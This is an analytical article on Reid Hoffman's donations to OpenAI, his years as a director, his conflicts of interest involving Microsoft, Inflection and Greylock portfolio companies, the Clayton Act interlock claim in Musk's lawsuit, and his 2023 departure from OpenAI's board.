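# Reid Hoffman at OpenAI: donor, director and supporter of Sam Altman

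## Hoffman's donations to OpenAI, 2015–2018

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn. He was one of the first donors to OpenAI, the AI developer that later released ChatGPT, and sat on its board from about the start of 2019 until early 2023. While on OpenAI's board, he also sat on Microsoft's board and co-founded an AI company that competed with OpenAI. He backed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

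Hoffman was born in California in 1967, studied at Stanford and then took a master's degree in philosophy at Oxford. He was on the first board of PayPal, the online payments company, and joined its staff in January 2000. Elon Musk was chief executive for part of that year and made Hoffman head of business development in a reorganisation, so the two had known each other for about fifteen years when OpenAI began. LinkedIn launched in 2003. Hoffman joined the venture firm Greylock in 2009 and Microsoft's board in March 2017, after Microsoft had bought LinkedIn. He and Altman were both involved in startup investing. Hoffman led an early funding round for Airbnb, which had come out of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that Altman was running by 2015.

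### A charity that lived on gifts

According to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) later filed against Musk, Altman proposed an AI lab to him in May 2015, and the founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. (OpenAI Nonprofit) in Delaware on 8 December. It was a charity, so it had no shareholders and nobody could draw its profits. A board of directors controlled it, and it ran on donations. Donors could claim a tax deduction but got nothing else in return. Musk had doubts about this structure from the start and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, but he became co-chair of the board with Altman.

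The public announcement came three days after the incorporation. The text, as posted on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, listed nine donors: Altman, Musk, Hoffman, chief technology officer Greg Brockman, Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston, the investor Peter Thiel (another PayPal colleague of Hoffman's), Amazon Web Services, the IT company Infosys, and YC Research. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

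That $1 billion total is almost useless as evidence of what Hoffman promised. The announcement did not break it down by donor, and Musk had suggested its size. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) quotes an email in which Musk asked for a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and said he would cover whatever the others did not provide. Altman had already asked Musk that October for a first commitment of $100 million, and for perhaps $30 million more over five years, according to an exchange in The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). Because Musk had offered to cover any shortfall, Hoffman's own pledge could have been almost any size.

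### How much Hoffman gave

There is no reliable total for Hoffman's donations to OpenAI in these years. The full yearly tax returns (Form 990-PF) of the Aphorism Foundation, his private grantmaking foundation, list individual grants but would leave out anything Hoffman paid himself. ProPublica's *Aphorism Foundation* page, which draws on those returns, shows Hoffman as co-president in 2015 and president by 2017, but it gives only yearly totals, with gaps at 2016 and 2018. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax data, fills both gaps with numbers from the 2019 return. OpenAI Nonprofit's return (Form 990, the equivalent for public charities) does not settle the matter either, because US law lets such a charity keep its donors' names out of the public copy.

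The totals do at least allow a comparison. The OpenAI figures below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page.

| Year | Donations to OpenAI Nonprofit | OpenAI Nonprofit's expenses | Aphorism's giving, all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | $11.2m | $23.4m |
| 2017 | $33.2m | $28.7m | $69.6m |
| 2018 | $49.9m | $51.5m | $111.0m |
| 2019 | $33.6m | $3.3m | $18.1m |

(Expenses collapse in 2019 because most of the work, and most of the payroll, had moved to a new for-profit arm.)

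From 2016 to 2018, Aphorism gave away more each year than OpenAI Nonprofit received from all donors, so the foundation's totals don't help establish the most it could have given OpenAI. In 2015, however, Aphorism paid out only about $5 million to all its recipients, so any donation it made to OpenAI in the founding month was at most that amount.

A list of OpenAI's major donors came out in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. The Verge's running coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, gives the list alongside the 2018 fundraising total. Hoffman's foundation, Aphorism, comes first, followed by Fidelity Charitable, the video game executive Gabe Newell, the Good Ventures foundation, Amazon Web Services and the trading firm Alameda Research. The order may mean nothing, but the list confirms that Hoffman gave through the foundation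 and that his gifts were large by the standards of OpenAI's donors. Some of the other money is hard to trace, because Fidelity Charitable gives on behalf of other people, whom the list doesn't identify.

Aphorism's 2019 return lists $14.6 million under the label "Summersafe (FKA OpenAI)". This was an investment in OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm, not a donation.

Musk's donations are better documented, because lawyers had reason to establish the amount. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk testified to giving roughly $38 million through quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices. That is about 29% of the $130.5 million that OpenAI Nonprofit took in from 2016 to 2019. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total that includes Hoffman's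 gifts as well as those of Good Ventures, Newell and others.

Donors' recollections need checking too. Adi Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, described OpenAI's lawyer confronting Musk with a 2023 post in which Musk put his donations at about $100 million. That figure was off by a factor of more than two, so a round number for Hoffman's donations deserves some suspicion until someone checks it against a tax return.

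### The gap that Musk left

By 2017 the founders had come to think that donations could not pay for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Their experiments with the video game Dota suggested that results kept improving as they added computing power. In July, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, estimated that AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Musk agreed over the summer that a for-profit company was the next step, but he and the other founders then fell out over who would control it.

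OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in a December post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In mid-September 2017 Musk outlined a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", but said this would change quickly and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. In the same letter they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement either. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup.

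By that date Musk had probably missed a payment already. His last quarterly gift of $5 million was in May 2017, according to a deposition that Robertson cited, so the next would have been due around August. Lopatto (2026), also reporting for The Verge, quoted an email from Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, about a payment that was ready to go out when he learned that funding "would be on pause until they came to terms". Because Musk's own staff recorded the pause at the time, the evidence for it does not depend on OpenAI's account. The two sides differ about the reason. Musk testified that he was losing confidence in Altman and Brockman during the negotiations. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the other founders thought no single person should control AGI.

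OpenAI Nonprofit spent $28.7 million in 2017, or about $7.2 million a quarter, so each instalment Musk withheld equalled roughly 70% of a quarter's costs. Musk kept paying the rent until 2020, but OpenAI lacked money for wages and day-to-day running. OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 post that after Musk withheld funding, "Reid Hoffman bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations."

The post gives no amount and no date for this, and leaves open whether the money was a gift or a loan. OpenAI published it days after Musk first sued, when it had every reason to cast Musk as the donor who walked away and somebody else as the one who stepped in. Altman's testimony two years later, that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash", has the same weakness. (Musk lost. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live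 updates*.)

The tax returns support part of the story, though these figures don't show what Hoffman gave. Donations more than doubled in 2017, to $33.2 million. Musk's quarterly gifts explain only about $10 million of that if he made two by May, so other people must have supplied most of the rest. OpenAI Nonprofit finished the year with net assets of $7.1 million, enough for three months at that year's rate of spending and less than two at the next year's. Its reserves were therefore small, as Altman said. But it also ran a surplus in 2017, so the gap looks more like a timing problem, with one large donor stopping before others had started, than a sign that the lab was about to close. Total liabilities at the end of 2017 were only $3.4 million, which suggests that the money was not a large unpaid loan.

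In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" against Google, and that expanding it would take a major increase in donations and more credible people on the board. He preferred to fold it into Tesla, his car company, but the others refused. On 20 February OpenAI (2018) published a short post, *OpenAI supporters*, which welcomed new donors, including Newell and the programmers Jed McCaleb and Jaan Tallinn, and announced that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution". The post also announced that Musk was leaving the board.

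This document is the best support for Hoffman's role, because OpenAI wrote it six years before the lawsuit. It was not candid about Musk's exit, which it attributed entirely to a potential conflict with Tesla's AI work, leaving out the fight over control. It also promised that Musk would continue to donate. But OpenAI had less obvious reason to invent a larger gift from Hoffman, who could have contradicted it, and the wording implies that he had already been giving. The evidence that Hoffman gave more as Musk withdrew is therefore fairly strong, but the document does not show that he met the payroll in late 2017, a claim that rests on OpenAI's word.

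Hoffman's donations left OpenAI well short of the money it needed. It wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 but got a little under $50 million, according to trial coverage, which agrees with the $49.9 million in its tax return. It spent $51.5 million that year. In December, Musk wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

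### Donor or co-founder?

Hoffman's motives are harder to establish than the gifts. The donations gave him no stake in OpenAI, so profit is a poor explanation for them, at least in the years before there was anything to invest in. In public, he is enthusiastic about AI. He calls himself "a tech optimist, not a tech utopian", talks of giving everyone a medical assistant and a tutor, and has dismissed proposals to pause AI development as "foolish" and "anti-humanist". Someone with those views might well fund a lab that promised to build AI for the public benefit. But he made these remarks years after the first gifts, when he had money in many AI companies, and they are better evidence of his views on the technology than of his reasons for donating in 2015 or giving a larger sum in 2018. Old ties may have mattered as much, since two of the other donors on the first list had been his colleagues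 at PayPal.

Some outlets have mistakenly called Hoffman a founder of OpenAI. Fortune (2015) counted him among the "entrepreneurs and scientists who've started OpenAI", and Technology Decisions' *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation* put him among the "founding members", together with Amazon Web Services and Infosys. Those "founding members" are the donors listed in the announcement.

In the announcement, OpenAI named seven engineers and scientists as the other founding members, alongside the leadership, and thanked the donors separately. In its 2025 court filing, OpenAI credits Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk with the launch. In November 2015, Altman told Musk he planned a board made up of the two of them and Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. Hoffman may have taken part in the early conversations, since the filing mentions unnamed guests at a dinner in July 2015,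 but the evidence supports describing him only as a "founding donor". OpenAI's tax returns for 2016, 2017 and 2018 do not list him as a director, and his name first appears in the return for 2019.

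## The board seat and the overlapping interests, 2019–2022

Hoffman joined OpenAI Nonprofit's board between 1 January and 11 March 2019. The nonprofit's 2018 tax return leaves him out, though it includes people who served for only part of that year, such as Musk, who is listed as resigning on 21 February. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP and named the nonprofit's eight directors. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were on the staff. The other five were Hoffman; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky, a charity executive; Tasha McCauley, later a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Shivon Zilis, who later joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as a plaintiff.

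The 2019 return, as ProPublica reproduces it, leaves out Zilis, whom OpenAI's post names, so the 2018 return could conceivably have left out Hoffman. But the earlier dates given elsewhere have weaker support. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in Musk's lawsuit, puts him on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft from March 2017. He joined Microsoft's board that month, and the agencies seem to have misread Musk's complaint. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives March 2018, perhaps a slip for March 2019. The date did not matter to the case. Hoffman was a donor in 2015 but not yet a director, and the return for 2016 lists only Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the chief operating officer.

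OpenAI Nonprofit did not pay Hoffman or most of the other outside directors, according to its returns from 2019 to 2023. But it paid Zilis $200,000 in 2020. She and Will Hurd, a former congressman who joined the board in 2021, then received between about $67,000 and $100,000 a year from related organisations.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI was short of money, so it created OpenAI LP, a partnership, which unlike a charity can take on investors. According to the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) filed by Musk, Zilis and Musk's AI company, X.AI, OpenAI registered the partnership in Delaware in September 2018 as SummerSafe, L.P., which explains the odd label in the accounts of Hoffman's foundation. The partnership employed about 100 people by the time of the announcement.

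OpenAI Nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees with stakes in it had to sign agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's published statement of principles, ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.

Hoffman became a director just as the job was changing. Donations to OpenAI Nonprofit dropped to $2.7 million in 2020, $3,066 in 2021 and $1,611 in 2022. The nonprofit finished 2022 with net assets of $18.6 million, while its board governed a company in which Microsoft was investing billions. Donors had become almost irrelevant to OpenAI's finances, and the board's main job was now to keep investors' interests from overriding the mission.

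As one safeguard, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and it expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to OpenAI Nonprofit.

The cap did not benefit the charity until a first-round investment had returned a hundredfold, which very few investments ever do. Below that level, these investors had the same reasons to want higher profits as investors in any other company. The cap would matter a great deal if OpenAI built AGI and made the enormous sums it hoped for, but it could not resolve the everyday conflicts between making money and being careful.

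OpenAI had two other rules about directors' financial interests. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at any one time, which meant at most three people on a board of eight. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI gave payouts to investors and employees as an example.

### The foundation's stake

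Hoffman's foundation, Aphorism, was one of the first-round investors. OpenAI disclosed the investment, but not the amount, in the same post that named the new board. The foundation's 2019 tax return lists the holding at $14.6 million. If that is what it paid, the cap would have let it collect up to $1.46 billion, about thirteen times what it gave away in 2018, its most generous year up to then.

There is a reasonable case that the rules were not meant for this kind of stake. The stake belonged to the foundation, and US law does not allow the head of a private foundation to pocket its gains, so Hoffman could not have grown richer by voting for a large payout. The cap also made the question partly one of which charity should get the money, since anything above the limit would go to OpenAI Nonprofit instead of Aphorism. A director with a personal stake, or an employee with equity, had a much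 more obvious temptation.

The case for counting it seems stronger, though. Hoffman was Aphorism's president, so he had a duty to look after its assets, which now included a claim on OpenAI LP's profits. As a director of OpenAI Nonprofit, he also had a duty to put the mission first, even if investors lost everything. A vote on payouts would have put those duties in conflict, whether or not any of the money reached him personally. Control over a billion dollars of charitable money also brings its holder influence and the chance to fund whatever they care about, which is partly why wealthy donors set up foundations.

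OpenAI's wording also fits this reading, because the voting rule covered conflicts between the mission and the interests of "limited partners" (the investors), and Aphorism was a limited partner. The safest course would have been to count Hoffman among the directors with stakes and keep him out of votes on payouts. OpenAI's post doesn't identify the directors it put in that group, so it doesn't show how the board treated him.

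### Microsoft on both sides

A larger conflict arose four months later. In July 2019 Microsoft, where Hoffman had been a director for two years, invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Kahn (2019) reported the main terms in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Brockman said Microsoft got a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit company. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to disclose its profit cap. OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as its preferred platform, so some of the cash would probably go back to Microsoft. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI.

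Hoffman owed a duty of loyalty to both parties. Microsoft's shareholders wanted a large stake at a low price, a high cap and plenty of technology to sell, and OpenAI Nonprofit's mission might call for the opposite on each of these. The definition of AGI was a particularly awkward case. Musk's complaint describes OpenAI Nonprofit's board as the body that decides when OpenAI has reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology. The complaint is a hostile document, but the AGI exclusion matches what Kahn reported in 2019. A Microsoft director on that board would have had a reason to put off the decision. (It never came up in Hoffman's time, since nobody seriously thought that OpenAI had built AGI by early 2023.)

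Hoffman held his OpenAI board seat in his own right, not as Microsoft's representative. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board and had not yet used it, which makes sense only if OpenAI regarded Hoffman's seat as his own. Hoffman had also been giving OpenAI money for years before Microsoft became involved. But he owed Microsoft the same duties regardless of how he got the OpenAI seat.

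The rules in OpenAI's March 2019 post dealt poorly with this because they covered directors who held stakes in OpenAI LP, not directors who sat on the boards of companies that did. Applied literally, the rules could have kept Hoffman out of a vote on payouts because of his foundation's $14.6 million, but not because of his Microsoft seat, where $1 billion was at issue. Microsoft announced another, much larger investment in January 2023, when he was still on both boards. Musk's complaint puts Microsoft's total investment at $13.75 billion.

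Directors usually handle a conflict like this by recusing themselves from the discussion or vote. It is unclear whether Hoffman recused himself from either company's decisions about the other. The 2025 court order mentions no recusal, and neither does *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023), a Fortune article about directors with interests in competing AI companies. That is weak evidence that he took part, because boards rarely publish such details, and Hoffman and Microsoft both declined to comment to Fortune. OpenAI did sometimes vouch for a director in public. In November 2023, Altman wrote that D'Angelo, whose company has a chatbot product, had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave.

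The experts Meyer interviewed disagreed about how much recusal can achieve. Douglas Chia, of Rutgers Law School, said that boards usually let the director stay on the board and ask them to leave the room when the conflict comes up. Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, doubted that this would work for AI, which affects "every aspect of operations and strategy". David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, said that companies there often recruit directors for how much they know about the rest of the industry.

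OpenAI and Microsoft probably saw it as Berger did. Both knew about Hoffman's other seat, and for most of this period they were partners with a common interest in OpenAI's success. He could also easily have sat out a single vote on the 2019 investment. But Minow's objection gets stronger as the partnership grows. Once OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computing power and much of its money, almost any important decision at OpenAI affected Microsoft, and a director who recused himself from all of them would have had little to do.

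### Musk's claim of an unlawful interlock

Musk's lawyers argued that the arrangement was illegal. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, which lawyers call an interlocking directorate. The law is meant to prevent rivals from coordinating or swapping sensitive information through a shared director, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that any harm occurred. Meyer wrote that the overlaps were legal because Section 8 applies only to publicly traded companies, but the text quoted in the court's order covers "any two corporations" above a certain size.

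Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024 without this claim. He added it on 14 November in an amended complaint, which made Hoffman, Microsoft and Deannah Templeton defendants. Templeton, a Microsoft executive, had been a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Hoffman was a defendant in only two of the 26 counts, the one under Section 8 and one under California's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors because Copilot competed with ChatGPT. The complaint also alleged that Hoffman's job at Greylock created an indirect interlock.

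The claim looks difficult to win on the merits, at least against Hoffman. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Microsoft announced Copilot for its office software in March 2023, the month Hoffman left OpenAI's board. The two products hardly competed while he was a director of both companies. Section 8 also gives a director a year's grace if the companies became competitors after he was elected. If the rivalry began with ChatGPT, Hoffman left well within that year.

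The size limits in the law were another obstacle. Section 8 does not apply if the competing sales are less than 2% of either company's total. Microsoft's revenue was about $198 billion in the year to June 2022, so it would have needed nearly $4 billion in sales that competed with OpenAI's. The complaint alleges that the companies met this threshold, but only "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge. Each corporation must also have more than about $49 million in capital and accumulated profits (the 2024 threshold), and OpenAI Nonprofit's own net assets were well below that. A court might have found this requirement met by counting the companies that the nonprofit controlled.

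OpenAI's lawyers mainly argued that there was "no live 'case or controversy'", because neither Hoffman nor Templeton had any connection with OpenAI's board by then. In January 2025, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the court that a resignation is not enough by itself to end a Section 8 case, since the person might take up a conflicting role again and the companies might still hold each other's secrets. Otherwise, any company could escape a case by having the director resign once somebody noticed. The agencies took no position on the facts about Hoffman.

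On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the Section 8 claim because the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no present or threatened injury that a court could remedy. She distinguished between a violation that stops after a lawsuit begins, which a court can still rule on, and one that was already over when the plaintiff sued. Hoffman had left about a year and a half before Musk asked for an injunction, and Templeton about four months before, so Musk's side had to show a real threat that the interlock would resume. They offered news articles and interviews in which Hoffman suggested that he had been unhappy about resigning, but the judge thought this was far too little.

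The judge never considered whether Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors, so the ruling left open whether Hoffman had held an unlawful interlock. He also remained in the case at first. MLex's *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025) reported in April that Hoffman and Templeton were asking the judge to throw out the claim under California law as well, and that Musk objected. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 22 May, still named Hoffman and still listed a Section 8 count, perhaps to preserve it for an appeal.

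By then the case was heading for a trial on other issues. In her March order, Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, possibly together with the related contract claims, and wanted to put everything else on hold. The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). If the judge kept to her plan, the jury never considered whether Hoffman's two seats were lawful, and its verdict has no bearing on that question.

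Hoffman kept his Microsoft board seat long after he gave up the one at OpenAI. On 2 June 2026 he told Microsoft that he would not stand for re-election. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), its notice to investors, states that his decision was not due to any disagreement with management. He wanted to concentrate on Manas, his drug-discovery startup, and to "get back to founder mode", according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft's Board* (2026). He remains a director until the annual shareholder meeting, which is scheduled for 8 December 2026 according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026).

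## Leaving the board, early 2023

Hoffman announced on Friday, 3 March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board, citing his work at Greylock. Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board* quotes his LinkedIn post, in which he wrote that he and Greylock would be investing in companies "like Tome and Coda" that use OpenAI's APIs. These APIs let other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models for a fee. Tome used them to generate slide presentations.

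As a director, Hoffman helped oversee the company that set those prices and decided which customers got new models first. He wrote that he had started to wonder whether his seat might look as if it led to "differential economic advancement", presumably meaning an unfair advantage for the companies he backed. According to NECN, he added that OpenAI and its board had been very careful to avoid conflicts so far, and that by leaving he could "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues".

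The parting was friendly in public. In a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2023), Hoffman called himself OpenAI's "ally" and Altman replied that he looked forward "to much more collaboration in the future!" Soon afterwards, in an interview with the technology newsletter Newcomer, *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*, Hoffman called the board "a fine one" and praised its diligence in keeping the for-profit company under the charity's control. A later profile in his own words, copied by the website Lessie AI, gives the same general reason for his exit, that he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest.

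News coverage often connected the departure with Inflection, the AI company Hoffman had co-founded a year earlier. Meyer wrote that the post referred to Hoffman's founding of Inflection. But the reason for leaving that news outlets quoted from the post concerns OpenAI's customers, and Inflection was a competitor. Reuters mentioned Inflection as background, in its own words, and NECN did not mention it. The post's opening lines name another competitor, Adept, in a list of AI startups that Greylock had funded.

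In *My five years on the OpenAI board*, Hoffman (2023) seems to date his start to early 2018, but the tax returns support a term of about four years. The court in Musk's lawsuit may have taken its date from that piece. Hoffman may have been counting the five calendar years from 2019 to 2023, or counting from early 2018, when he increased his donations.

### A seat that ended in February

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit's Form 990, lists Hoffman as a director "Through February 6, 2023". If the date is right, he left the board 25 days before the post announcing his departure.

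Some of the return's dates may reflect paperwork rather than the events themselves, since it has Altman's board seat ending on 19 November 2023, two days after the board announced his removal. But Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury, and an error of a few days would not explain a gap of nearly four weeks.

The gap doesn't show whose idea the departure was, since a director might well take a few weeks to agree on a statement whether he chose to resign or the chief executive asked him to go. The February date does put the decision closer to the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and Microsoft's new investment in January 2023. Either would have been a good reason to look again at what the directors owned and whom else they worked for, although no direct evidence shows that either prompted Hoffman's exit.

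In the same return, OpenAI reported that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, required directors to disclose their interests every year, and regularly monitored and enforced compliance. Asked to describe how it monitored and enforced compliance, OpenAI wrote that its secretary reminds directors and officers of the policy once a year and answers any questions they have.

That is weak support for Hoffman's statement that the board had been very careful, though charities often keep such answers short and OpenAI may have done more than it wrote down. OpenAI also reported no business dealings of the kind the form asks about between the charity and its directors or companies they controlled. The question would not have covered Tome, because Tome bought API access from OpenAI's for-profit side and Hoffman did not control it.

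### Altman's reported request

Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account on 19 November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Altman. People familiar with the situation told Semafor that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it. One of them said that Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people that the company largely existed to help its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Altman did not respond to Semafor's questions, and Hoffman declined to comment through a spokeswoman.

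This account and Hoffman's can be partly reconciled. Altman could have insisted that Hoffman leave because of a conflict of interest, and Hoffman could then have written, truthfully, that he was leaving to avoid one. The accounts differ on whose decision it was. They also seem to differ on which companies mattered, since Hoffman stressed the startups that bought from OpenAI and Semafor's sources stressed the one that competed with it.

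Semafor did not identify its sources or explain how they knew. It published the story while Altman's allies were negotiating his return, so somebody may have wanted to present the loss of Hoffman as a mistake that had left Altman exposed. But the story did not obviously serve either man, since it made Altman partly responsible for his own weak position and suggested that Hoffman's announcement had left out something important. Semafor also dated the request slightly late, placing it in the spring when the tax return shows Hoffman had already left by early February, perhaps because it went by the date of the public announcement.

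Interviews that Musk's lawyers cited in court give some support to the claim that Hoffman was unhappy about leaving, though the lawyers had an interest in reading them that way. More than one source therefore suggests that he left reluctantly. It is plausible that Altman asked him to go, which would explain the reluctance, but that claim depends on Semafor's unnamed sources.

### Customers and competitors

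If Altman did insist, he had a reasonable case, and a stronger one than Hoffman's post made for him.

The customer conflict already existed, but it was fairly mild. Hoffman had joined Tome's board when Greylock invested in 2021, according to Meyer, and a biography from this period, the Berggruen Institute's *Reid Hoffman*, lists him as a director of Coda, which makes software for shared documents. As a director of Tome he should have wanted cheap access to OpenAI's models and an early look at new ones, while as a director of OpenAI Nonprofit he should have wanted no favours for Tome. But most decisions about the API affected every customer alike, and Hoffman could have stayed out of the few that singled out a company he had backed.

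But the list of such companies kept growing. Greylock had backed at least 37 AI companies by May 2023, according to a press profile quoted in *One of the fun things about sitting on 11 boards* (2023). Even after leaving OpenAI's board, Hoffman sat on the boards of 11 technology companies and eight nonprofits. The post raises the fair question of whether someone with that many seats can concentrate on what is best for any one company. OpenAI's tax return listed an average of three hours a week for his board work, the same as for the other outside directors.

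Some of the companies Greylock invested in were trying to do the same kind of work as OpenAI. *The Intelligent Future*, a Greylock podcast episode, credited Hoffman and his partner Saam Motamedi with leading many of the firm's AI investments, and listed Inflection and Adept among the startups. Greylock was the first investor in Adept, which introduced its first large model in 2022. According to Greylock, Adept's founding team included key contributors to OpenAI's largest models. So while Hoffman was an OpenAI director, his firm was funding former OpenAI researchers to build a competing system.

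Inflection was the most direct conflict, because Hoffman co-founded it. He had met Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, while getting to know the heads of the big AI labs in the years before OpenAI. Suleyman later joined Greylock, where Hoffman introduced him as "a builder at heart" in *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*. Greylock then incubated Inflection, supporting it from its earliest stage. Hoffman, Suleyman and the researcher Karén Simonyan announced the company in March 2022, about eleven months before Hoffman left OpenAI's board.

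Hoffman did not hide the connection. The Department of Defense's *Reid Hoffman*, a biography apparently from October 2022, lists him as "Co-Founder of Inflection AI" above his job at Greylock. OpenAI must have known about Inflection for most of a year and let him stay. The co-founder title doesn't show how much work he did there, and Semafor's own reporter thought he was not running the company day to day. But the title fits awkwardly with the claim that Inflection was mainly a favour to Suleyman. In the Newcomer interview, Hoffman spoke of Inflection as "we" and said it was building its own models, and products on top of them, which it had not yet described in public.

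The product turned out to be Pi, a chatbot meant to be a friendly companion, released in early May 2023, two months after Hoffman's announcement. Fortune called it a good listener in its headline and asked whether that was enough. In June Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to *The $650 Million Conflict* (2025), a blog post about the company. The investors included Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Hoffman himself.

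This timing helps explain why a conflict that OpenAI had tolerated in 2022 became harder to accept in 2023. When Inflection started, OpenAI mostly sold other businesses access to its models. ChatGPT made OpenAI a consumer chatbot company within weeks, while Inflection was preparing its own consumer chatbot.

Hoffman's own remarks to Newcomer are the best evidence that this mattered. He said DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had been ready four months before its release in 2022, and that he knew because he had been playing with it. Asked about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, he said he had seen it but could not say much, because former directors have a duty of confidentiality.

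There is no sign that Hoffman passed any of this to Inflection. But someone who knows what the market leader will release in four months will give better advice about what to build, even without revealing a secret and perhaps without noticing where the advice came from. Leaving the room for a vote does not prevent this. The only real remedies are to withhold the information from the director, which makes him a poor director, or for him to choose one of the two companies.

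### Was he worth keeping?

In an opinion section of the same article, Semafor's reporter argued that Altman had made a mistake, because a startup can be better off with an experienced director who appears to have a conflict of interest than with an inexperienced one who doesn't. Hoffman had spent years building and funding companies, and knew how to handle disputes between managers and boards. Inflection seemed a very different kind of company from OpenAI. Its failure would have made no real difference to Hoffman's wealth or reputation, so he had little reason to leak OpenAI's secrets or sabotage its plans.

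The argument about experience is good, and it looked especially good the week it appeared, when OpenAI's remaining directors had just dismissed Altman and were struggling with the consequences. The argument about incentives is weaker because it covers what Hoffman stood to lose if Inflection failed but not what he stood to gain if it succeeded. Investors valued Inflection at $4 billion within months of his departure. If it had come to rival OpenAI, Hoffman would also have gained a good deal of prestige as its co-founder, and people who are already rich tend to care about prestige.

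The corporate governance experts Meyer interviewed a month later took a stricter view. They were mostly discussing Hoffman's seat at Microsoft, but their reasoning applies at least as well to OpenAI. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," said Charles Elson, who founded a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware. Nell Minow thought directors in this position should decide which company comes first and give up the other seat to someone independent. Douglas Chia gave the main objection to recusal, that the director still knows too much about both businesses.

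Meyer's article includes a close precedent. Schmidt sat on Apple's board while running Google, and had to resign in 2009 after the two companies began to compete in smartphones. As with OpenAI and Inflection, holding both roles became a problem as the companies' businesses converged.

David Berger, the Silicon Valley lawyer, argued the other side, saying that people in California often think knowledge creates value by spreading between companies. He pointed to the state's strong laws against agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. He thought the question was whether a company trusts a director's character enough to accept the risk. He conceded that this closeness has drawbacks, including the risk of monopolies and of very rich people losing touch with the outside world.

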